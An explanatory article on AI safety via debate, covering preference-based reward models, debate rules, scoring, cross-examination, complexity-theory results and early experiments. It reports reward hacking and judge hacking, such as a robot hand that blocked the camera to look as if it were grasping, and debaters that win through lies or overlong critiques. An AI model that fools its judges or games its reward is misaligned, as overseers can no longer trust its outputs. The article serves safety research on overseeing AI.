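# AI Safety via Debate: Training on Human Verdicts, and Whether It Brings Out Human Reasons

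## Why ask people to judge arguments instead of answers

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on human judgment. Two AI systems, the debaters, make short statements arguing for their answers to a question. A person, the judge, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the debater that won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method as a way to supervise systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check directly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) added the aim of learning the reasoning behind people's preferences as well as the preferences themselves.

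Both purposes address weaknesses in the usual way of training AI systems on human judgments, in which people compare answers without seeing an argument.

### Training from human judgments

Many of the things people want from a machine are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, so somebody has to supply a rule for computing that reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons instead of a hand-written rule. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Without anyone writing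 a formula for a good backflip, a simulated robot learned to do one after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The reward model gives every output a score, r, and turns a pair of scores into a probability that a person will prefer output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

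Developers of language models use much the same recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its standard form. A model first learns to imitate answers written by people. People then compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. In one example, taken from a collection of real comparisons, two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check. The person preferred the second answer, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was because of the name, the caution or just the fuller sentence. The reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of similar comparisons.

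### Reward hacking

A reward model estimates what people want, and training optimizes answers against that estimate. Suppose an answer's score is its true worth plus some error. A search for the highest score will find good answers, but also answers whose scores are too high because of a large error. The harder the search, the more these errors determine which answers are chosen. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is given, without doing the task better.

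A reward model can predict people's choices well on average and still fail in this way. Liu and colleagues explain that training moves the system towards outputs that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, so the reward model's accuracy on those comparisons is a poor guide to how well it scores the new outputs. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits the damage. The symptoms are often mundane, such as the repetitive and overlong answers that Liu and colleagues mention. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds formatting and flattering agreement to the features that reward models wrongly score highly.

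Two early cases show that training on human comparisons can go wrong because of errors in the reward model or because the person judging is fooled. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model was flawed, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training fixed this. In the other case, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the person watching as if it were grasping. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded the same trick, so OpenAI had to add thick white lines to the scene as a visual aid.

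Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the system exploits the judge's own errors, as in the robot hand example. It matters more for debate than the Pong failure does, because debate relies on human verdicts by design.

Since then, developers have found substitutes for some of the human labour. Liu and colleagues describe two substitutes. In the first, another AI model does the comparing, which is cheap but brings in that model's biases. In the second, developers train the model on rewards that an outside check can confirm. Neither helps much when the question is what people value and nobody can look up the answer.

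### When the answer is too hard to judge

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. On the easiest tasks, a person can show the machine what to do, for example by labelling a picture. On harder tasks, a person can't do the task but can recognize a good result, as with the robot's backflip. On still harder tasks, the result has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. An AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong, and then somebody has to point that out too. This leads to debate, in which one system makes a claim, another attacks it, and they continue until a person has enough information to decide.

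In a talk at EA Global London in 2018, Askell gave the example of a large group of industrial robots working together. She could not say whether they were doing a good job overall, but she could say whether one small action by one robot would have one small result. Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for attempts to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot assess unaided. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says the hope is to trace every answer people rely on back to a setting in which a human fully understood why it was correct.

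*AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, 2018), the abstract of a seminar held days after OpenAI announced the method, describes debate as a way for AI to help with supervision by pointing out flaws in any proposed action. A related method is amplification, in which people break hard questions into easier ones and a model learns to give answers consistent with the breakdown. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving was inspired by amplification and the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

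### Why direct answers fall short

Difficulty is only part of the problem. Irving and Askell give four reasons why people may answer wrongly when asked directly whether something is better or worse.

Irving and Askell expect direct questions to draw mostly on fast, intuitive judgment, but they want a mixture of that and slower deliberation. People's biases include both errors of reasoning and ethical biases, such as favouring members of their own group. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), notes that judgments about how wrong an action is can shift when the question includes the word "morally", and that people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complex.

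People also lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions call for more kinds of expertise than any one person has. People's thinking capacity is limited too. No amount of information lets a person work out the best move in a complicated chess position in a few seconds, or design the best transit system for a city.

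The remaining reason is that what counts as correct sometimes depends on a community. In a trust game, one player, the investor, hands money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right thing may be to return at least half in one community and a different amount in another. Irving and Askell suggest that a researcher could learn a community's standard by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return.

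Arguments seem to help with some of these problems more than others. A debater can supply a missing fact, name a bias, or break a long calculation into pieces small enough to check. It can help less when the correct answer depends on a community, because it can only report what the members think, and a judge from outside needs some independent way to check that report.

### Putting the argument into the question

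Irving and Askell propose replacing the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" In the malpractice case, a layperson who hears only that a patient suffered nerve damage after an operation can do little better than guess. If someone adds that the surgeon skipped a routine check that would have caught the problem, the layperson has a fact to reason from.

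*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says only that direct questions "may be less accurate". Experiments are needed to find out whether that holds for real people, so the paper calls for social scientists to run debates with people in all three roles. The language models of 2019 could not take part because they could not yet argue well enough in ordinary language.

The new question also raises the problem of who chooses S, which the old one did not. A single adviser rewarded for persuading would choose whatever S was most persuasive to the listener, whether or not it was true. Debate gives the choice to two opponents, each of which gains by exposing flaws in the other's arguments.

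Askell also argues in her talk that training on human values might take millions or tens of millions of short interactions, and that reasons could make each one more informative. Learning that people prefer an omelette to 1,000 hot dogs teaches a single fact, while learning that people like to eat a certain amount at a meal makes a whole class of questions about food unnecessary. Similarly, a system that has learned that people put necessary health care ahead of light entertainment doesn't need to be taught separately whether a family short of medicine would rather have an amusing book. Askell grants that direct questions could in principle teach all of this too, and claims only that reasons might teach it faster.

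These are separate benefits. An argument may help a judge reach a better verdict but tell us little about what the judge cares about in general. We get the savings Askell describes only if the argument expresses something that will also guide the judge's choices in other cases.

### Reflective equilibrium

Calling a person's direct answer wrong requires a standard to compare it with. In a thought experiment, Irving and Askell imagine that the person has all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helps to avoid them. One could then define an AI system as aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want, if it matches the answer the person would give under those conditions.

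They call this state reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to mean adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. The term is now used well beyond his political philosophy. For example, *Rawls's Wide Reflective Equilibrium as a Method for Engaged Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Doorn and Taebi, 2017) discusses it as a way for different disciplines to work together on technological risks.

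Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the picture of people as perfectly rational creatures inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If that picture is wrong, removing the errors might not leave a set of true preferences. Someone who hears the same arguments in a different order might settle on a different answer, and the thought experiment doesn't specify which order is right. Even where the idea applies, Irving and Askell expect disagreements between people and cultures to remain.

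They reply that debate does not need the idea to be sound, because trying to convince a judge by argument makes sense even if the judge relies on intuition and emotion. That seems right for running a debate, but it weakens any claim that debate approximates what people would think on full reflection. Without a definite end point, nobody can measure how close a verdict has come to it. Researchers can measure more modest things, such as whether judges find the right answer more often with a debate than without one, and whether they stand by their verdicts after further objections.

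### Three senses of "reason"

Askell describes debate as a method "for trying to learn human reasons". "Reason" covers several things here, and an example from her talk helps separate them. Someone wants to buy a bicycle. One debater recommends a red road bike, and the other recommends a blue fixie, a bike with a single fixed gear, which costs $100 less. The first debater then says the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills, and the buyer picks it.

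Suppose she would have taken the cheaper bike if nobody had mentioned the hills. Then the hills are a *convincing reason*, a consideration that changes a judge's verdict when someone states it. An experimenter could test for this by showing the debate to two groups of similar buyers, with the statement about the hills included for only one group.

An *operative reason* is what moved a person to choose as she did, whether or not she can report it. Suppose the buyer had settled on the red bike before the debate began because a friend she admires rides one. Her operative reason was the friend, and the hills didn't affect her choice, though she might sincerely mention them if asked. Even when a debater's statement does change the verdict, the reason it gives may not be the operative one. The statement may have worked because the debater sounded like an expert, in which case a remark about tyre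 pressure in the same tone would have worked just as well.

Suppose the other debater objects that her route to work follows the river and that she has not cycled up a hill in years. If she then decides that the hills don't matter, they convinced her only while nobody challenged them. If she answers that she wants to start riding up there at weekends, and no better objection changes her mind, the hills are an *endorsed reason*, a consideration she still accepts after hearing the best objections to it. This standard is much weaker than reflective equilibrium because it requires good objections but not unlimited time or knowledge.

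Whether a claim is true is separate from all of these. Whether a road bike climbs more easily than a fixie depends on gears and gradients, whatever the buyer thinks. Many true claims about the two bikes won't be reasons for her, and a debater can convince her very effectively with a false one, such as an invented safety recall of the blue fixie. Objections will expose some false claims, but one that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can check may go undetected.

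These differences don't arise in Askell's example because she assumes that the hills really do matter more to the buyer than the $100, and that each debater can expose the other's lies. Irving and Askell's rough definition of human values also mixes two of the senses. It covers whatever "causes people to choose one option over another", which is the operative reason, but "suitably corrected by reflection", which brings in the endorsed one. The reward in a debate depends on the verdict rather than on either kind of reason, so training favours whatever convinces the judge. A debater that wins by inventing a recall gets the same reward as one that wins by citing the hills.

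## How a debate is set up and scored

In debate the training reward comes from a game, so the rules of the game determine what training encourages. Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question, q. It can come with background material, such as a CV for the question "Should we interview Eve?"
2. Each debater states an answer. These are a₀ and a₁, and they may be the same.
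3. The debaters take turns making statements, s₀, s₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript, which consists of q, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If the judge picks the first debater with probability p, that debater's expected payoff is 2p − 1 and its opponent's is 1 − 2p, which always add up to zero. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but nobody has a definition of honesty that could be used to compute such a reward. With a shared reward, the debaters could also collude on lies that sound consistent, which a zero-sum game gives them no reason to do.

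Once training is over, the system can stop after stating its answer in step 2, because training has already pushed it towards answers that win debates. It could still simulate a debate privately to improve a difficult answer. A user who sees only the answer has to trust that the training worked, because there is no opponent to object.

### What the judge looks for

The instruction to the judge can be a single sentence: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A debater can fall short of this by saying something true but useless, such as recommending Bali because it is an island, or by inventing something that would be useful if it were true, such as an airport strike.

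Irving and colleagues also want the judge to punish misleading statements once the opponent exposes them, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. Competitive debating penalizes speakers for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, but here a debater can ignore nine good points and attack the tenth, because one exposed flaw can be enough to lose. This keeps debates short, though judges may find it unnatural. For example, a judge may still believe a debater's moving point after the opponent shows that a weaker one was misleading. The rule also needs adjusting when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence. Debaters can then state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated it.

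Later experiments gave judges different instructions. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles that people held at OpenAI in late 2019. They told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A judge can then accept whatever both debaters agree on and look for evidence of a lie, which is easier than weighing two whole cases. In real training both debaters might lie, but Barnes and colleagues argue that the best strategy is still to be honest if honesty beats every dishonest strategy when the assumption holds. They worry more that such a judge may not reliably reward a debater for lying *less*, which could make honesty hard to learn gradually.

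Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, were more lenient about lies. Their debaters, mostly members of a university debating team, argued about short stories that the judge had not read. Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish every exposed lie as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge can't always tell a mistake from a lie. Judges still usually turned against anyone caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer made a false statement that the opponent exposed.

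### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues use the question "Where should I go on vacation?" as an example. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick it. The Alaska debater then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better. The Bali debater replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, Bali wins.

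*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives another way the debate could have gone. The Alaska debater says that Bali is far too hot, and the Bali debater replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the Bali debater replies that it is January. The debate tree contains all the exchanges that could take place on a question, and a single debate follows one line of argument through it. Skilled debaters choose that line by thinking ahead to the replies.

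For an example with a small tree, suppose each debater makes only one statement after the answers, and the Alaska debater speaks first. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Alaska debater's statement | Bali debater's reply | Chance that the judge picks Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Your passport won't arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | 20% |
| Your passport won't arrive in time | Bali has nicer beaches | 85% |
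| Bali is too hot | You prefer too hot to too cold | 10% |
| Bali is too hot | The hotels have air conditioning | 30% |

To solve the tree, start with the last statement and work backwards. The Bali debater wants the lowest number it can get. It would answer the passport objection with the expedited service, leaving Alaska with 20%, and the complaint about heat with the judge's own preference, leaving 10%. The Alaska debater can work this out in advance, so it chooses the passport objection:

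max( min(20%, 85%), min(10%, 30%) ) = max(20%, 10%) = 20%

Both debaters are playing optimally, meaning neither could raise its chance of winning by arguing differently. If the Alaska debater switched to arguing about the heat, its chance would fall from 20% to 10%. If the Bali debater answered the passport objection by praising the beaches, its chance would fall from 80% to 15%. A Bali debater that lacked information about the expedited service might make that mistake and lose despite having the better answer, so the debaters need to be capable and well matched.

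The same method works for the opening answers. A debater that opens with Alaska against Bali has a 20% chance of winning. If it opens with Bali instead, its opponent can answer Alaska and win, we assume, 20% of the time, or also answer Bali and win 50% of the time. The opponent does better with Bali, which leaves the first debater with a 50% chance too. Under optimal play, both debaters therefore recommend Bali.

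### The central claim

The calculation uses only the judge's reactions, so a debater who invents a passport service could win as easily as one who cites a real service. Optimal play produces true answers only if lies lose. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Suppose the expedited service really takes six weeks. The Alaska debater can refute the Bali debater's lie with one fact, the passport office's published waiting times. The Bali debater then needs another lie, perhaps that the page is out of date. Each new lie has to be consistent with the earlier ones and gives the Alaska debater something else to check. This only works if the judge can check something. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

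"AI Safety via Debate" expresses three further hopes that depend on this claim being true. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where both sides play optimally, each debater would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and look for details the other had missed. The second is that self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. The third is that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures, so developers would give up little by using debate. The claim doesn't guarantee any of these results, since training could fail to find refutations even if lies were easy to refute in principle.

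Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical, and it may hold for some questions and judges but not for others. Theorists have looked for rules that guarantee good outcomes with an idealised judge. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with guarantees for dominant strategies, which are best whatever the opponent does. The guarantees cover only problems that are "sufficiently stable", roughly those where small errors in the judge's probabilities don't change the result. They don't establish whether an actual person will recognise a refutation.

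### Agreeing, and admitting ignorance

In the 2018 game, debaters can choose their own answers, unlike a lawyer, who has to argue for the client. Irving and colleagues see this as a safeguard because no debater is assigned to fool the judge. If both debaters answer Bali, the judge can still decide which gave more useful true information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also allows ties and predicts many between strong, honest debaters, because a debater would lose by disagreeing with a true statement.

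Debaters can't change their answers. If the Alaska debater responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", it should lose even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. In an ordinary conversation, switching to Hawaii would be useful. The rule makes sense only because training is supposed to produce debaters that would have thought of Hawaii at the start.

When a question is too hard for the debaters or would take too long to settle, a debater can win by admitting ignorance and showing that the ignorance is justified. For example, it might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat this argument, its opponent has to name an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't think is offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska.

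Irving and colleagues give a cleaner example with a board game and a debate limited to 100 moves. One debater claims ignorance, saying that the game will go on too long to settle within the limit. The two then play, with this debater trying to delay and its opponent trying to win quickly. A win by the opponent within 100 moves refutes the claim, and surviving all 100 supports it.

If judges accept pleas of ignorance too readily, debaters will learn to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice that, because the system would stop giving useful answers. It is harder to spot a debater pleading ignorance about a question it could have answered, because nothing in the transcript will reveal this if its opponent fails to show it.

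### When to stop

In the holiday debate, Bali looked right at first, then Alaska, then Bali again, so a judge who felt sure after any of the first few statements could have been wrong. For this reason, Irving and colleagues have a debate end when a debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

Debates also have a fixed length limit, which might cut off an argument that is still changing the judge's mind. Experimenters can test for this by asking the judge's opinion after different statements. If the opinion settles before the end, the limit probably made little difference. If each statement still reverses it, the verdict depends on who spoke last. A settled opinion can still be wrong, for instance when a judge decided at the beginning and ignored everything after that.

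Michael and colleagues built this kind of polling into their debates. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% has to expect another round to raise this to about 83% for the extra round to be worth its price. The penalty stops judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen the whole story.

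Some judges ended debates too soon. Of the debates with a wrong verdict, 25% had lasted only one round, so the debaters had no chance to answer each other's opening statements. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate right after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the argument that caused the switch. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. However, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no improvement from adding turns when AI models were the judges. The debaters in that study weren't trained to debate, and training might help them use extra turns better.

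The scoring rule can also affect how debaters behave near the end. If only winning counts, a debater that expects to lose has reason to gamble. It might search for an unlikely but important argument, which helps the judge, or try a desperate lie. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award points on a scale, so that debaters have no reason to take gambles that lower their average score. Michael and colleagues gave each debater log₂ of the judge's final probability for its answer, which is −1 at 50%, −2 at 25% and about −4.3 at 5%. A debater therefore risks a large penalty if it makes a statement that might leave the judge almost certain of the other answer.

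### Assigned or free sides

In most experiments, the experimenter assigns one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, then checks how often the judge picks the correct answer. Irving and colleagues recommend this setup for testing the central claim because people tend to tell the truth, so debaters who chose their own answers might give no lies to refute. If an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally should adopt it.

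If AI models choose their own positions, they might also defend the same one in different words. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers assigned positions to avoid this, because the models' earlier training had made them fairly truthful.

Assigned sides are less attractive for training. A debater assigned a wrong answer can earn its reward only by convincing the judge of something false, so training would give it practice in deception. Letting debaters choose their sides avoids this, but they may disagree little and could get out of practice at spotting lies. Success with assigned sides is evidence that honesty can win, but it doesn't show that debaters free to choose would discover this.

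### Turn order and the last word

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* notes that when debaters alternate, the last to speak may have an advantage because nobody can answer its final statement. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker.

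An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed it to a model judge one pixel at a time, up to four pixels. The honest player won on 51.0% of images when it moved first and on 68.4% when the liar did. In another version, the liar had to name its false digit before play began. The honest player then won on 83.8% and 86.7% in those same conditions, so the gap shrank from about 17 percentage points to about 3. Some of the improvement came from making the liar's task harder, because it now had to lead the judge to the digit it had named rather than to any wrong digit. Even so, the result supports having debaters commit to their answers before they argue.

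With simultaneous turns, each debater sees only the statements from earlier rounds, so neither gets the last word, but the game may be harder to learn. Irving and colleagues also suggest holding two debates with the order reversed and asking the judge who did better overall, which doubles the judge's reading. Another option is to give the disadvantaged debater bonus points, as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 points because moving first is an advantage. This would need a judge who can give fine-grained scores.

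Speaking first can also help a debater by setting the terms of the discussion. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters break a physics problem down incorrectly and then make claims that were individually true. This tended to go badly for an honest debater who could only object. Under their later rules, both debaters presented a case at the same time and then attacked each other's. Michael and colleagues also used simultaneous opening statements, but had the debaters take turns after that.

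### Questions from the judge

A silent judge may misunderstand the question without either debater knowing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate at OpenAI about computational complexity in which a layperson who said little misread the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake had they known about it. In the next debate, the organisers let the judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. That was a single debate on a different question, so it is weak evidence that letting judges ask questions made the difference.

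A judge's questions help the honest debater find the misunderstanding, but they also show a dishonest debater what the judge is likely to believe. The replies can also give away clues unrelated to the argument, since human liars may hesitate or take longer to answer. OpenAI therefore showed the finished transcript to additional judges who had not been present. Michael and colleagues let judges write questions but hid each round's statements until both debaters had submitted theirs.

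### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues began with loosely structured debates, but found that dishonest debaters could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them or repeat their best points, so they made the rules stricter. Each debater now supports its position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and its opponent raises objections. The debater then concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and this repeats until the judge has only a narrow disagreement to settle.

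These rules made ambiguity more damaging. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts 5 twice. Whichever half its opponent attacks, the debater can say that "between" includes 5 in that half.

Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The opponent puts its question to a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. That copy doesn't know which half is under attack. If it says that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10, the only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that there are two is false. If it counts 5 in both halves, the opponent can point out that the halves overlap. The opponent may ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so a debater that answers inconsistently risks being caught.

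This is practical for AI models because developers can copy them. Human debaters need a substitute for a copy, such as a teammate who leaves the room and answers separately. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which debaters can also inspect each other's internal workings and show the judge what they find.

Cross-examination can also save the judge work. In a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. However, Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater gains by being unpredictable to the copy arguing against it while still giving the same answers as its own earlier copies. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle down.

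### A critic instead of a rival answer

Some recent experiments use only one proposed answer per problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's stance or argument, and decides whether the answer is correct.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. They asked the judge for eight separate votes on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In one version the critic had the last word, and in another the solver could reply. They also tried two instructions for the critic, one to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws, and the other to make the strongest case against every solution. The scoring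 was the same under both instructions, so a critic gained nothing by confirming a correct solution and could gain by persuading the judge to reject it.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by requiring critiques to be 50 to 150 words long, though this sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error clearly.

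A critic works well for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of the alternatives. It works less well for the holiday question, because a critic could tell the judge that Alaska is cold in January, but without a rival answer the judge might never hear that Bali is an option.

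## How a few short statements can stand for a long argument

The holiday debate ended with the expedited passport service. Neither debater mentioned the hotels in Alaska or the price of the flights, though either fact could have changed the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues accept that a debate leaves out most of what matters. They say the full reason for an answer is the whole debate tree, and that a single line of argument is evidence about that tree as long as strong opponents chose it. The Alaska debater could have attacked Bali on any ground, so it probably chose the passport because it had nothing better. When that attack failed, the judge had some reason to think its other attacks would have failed too.

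Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, and nobody can check them all. But an amateur who watches two professionals play one game can see who won and guess that the winner is the stronger player, without being able to assess any of the moves.

If debaters could choose among ten sensible statements at every turn, a debate of six statements would follow just one of a million possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues think long arguments are usually long because they have many branches. Debaters can also shorten an argument in which each step depends on the one before. One debater states what holds at the halfway point, the other picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this with that half. Ten such choices are enough to narrow a chain of 1,000 steps to a single step.

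All of this depends on the strength of the debaters. If the Alaska debater overlooks a fatal objection to Bali, the transcript looks the same as it would if there were none.

### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Complexity theory gives the idea an exact form. It is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough test of whether a computation is feasible.

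P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but can be checked by a program in polynomial time, such as a very large sudoku. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE includes all of NP, and NP includes all of P. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP and that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved either.

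Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Which questions H can answer correctly depends on how much information the AI systems give it about each question, q.

| What H receives besides q | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One proposed solution, x | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
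| A statement x and a reply y | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P, which includes NP |
| Polynomially many statements, in turns | Some x₀, for every x₁, some x₂ and so on, gives 1 | PSPACE |

In their analogy, the first row corresponds to training a system to imitate human answers, the second to training it on human judgments of its answers, and the last to debate.

*AI Safety via Debate* proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because it uses the textbook result that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form of the table's last row. Alice, who argues for yes, makes the choices that begin with "some", and Bob makes those that begin with "every". If the true answer is yes, Alice can make H output 1 whatever Bob says, and if it is no,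 Bob can make H output 0 whatever Alice says. H runs only once, on the single line of argument that the two produced.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect any practical AI system to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem gives them hope that the debaters and their training, rather than the judge, will limit what debate can do.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. For a small version, suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They then do the same with that half.

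| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, then 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, then 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, then 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four halvings, the judge has one number to check, 15. It equals 3 times 5, so Alice loses. The judge did four additions to check that each pair of counts added up to the one before, and then tested one number. She never saw any evidence about the other fifteen numbers, and she didn't learn that the right total is 6.

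Hiding the extra prime somewhere else wouldn't have helped Alice. Two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total, so whenever a total is false, at least one of its halves is also false, and Bob can challenge that half. If Alice had said 6 and divided it correctly each time, every challenge would have led to a number she had described correctly, and Bob would have lost.

But the verdict doesn't prove that 7 is wrong, because Alice would also have lost if she had started with the right total and made a mistake while dividing it. The judge can infer that the total is wrong only by assuming that Alice played well.

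For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes 200 halvings, while the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The debaters still have to do the counting, because Bob can't pick the false half unless he can tell which count is wrong. The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

A judge can settle a debate by reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a version in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs. If the computation has about a million steps, the judge reads 23 binary digits: 20 to identify the step, and one each for the result and the two inputs. They prove that this approach works for everything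 debate can efficiently decide, and that the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They too assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would show a similar saving.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues reported only one experiment in full in 2018, the game with handwritten digits, whose four-pixel version showed the advantage of moving second. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection. The judge was a small image classifier trained in advance to name a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

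| Pixels shown | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The debate figures are averages over both turn orders. In the last column, the judge compared only the two digits in dispute. This is easier than choosing among ten, but it probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked.

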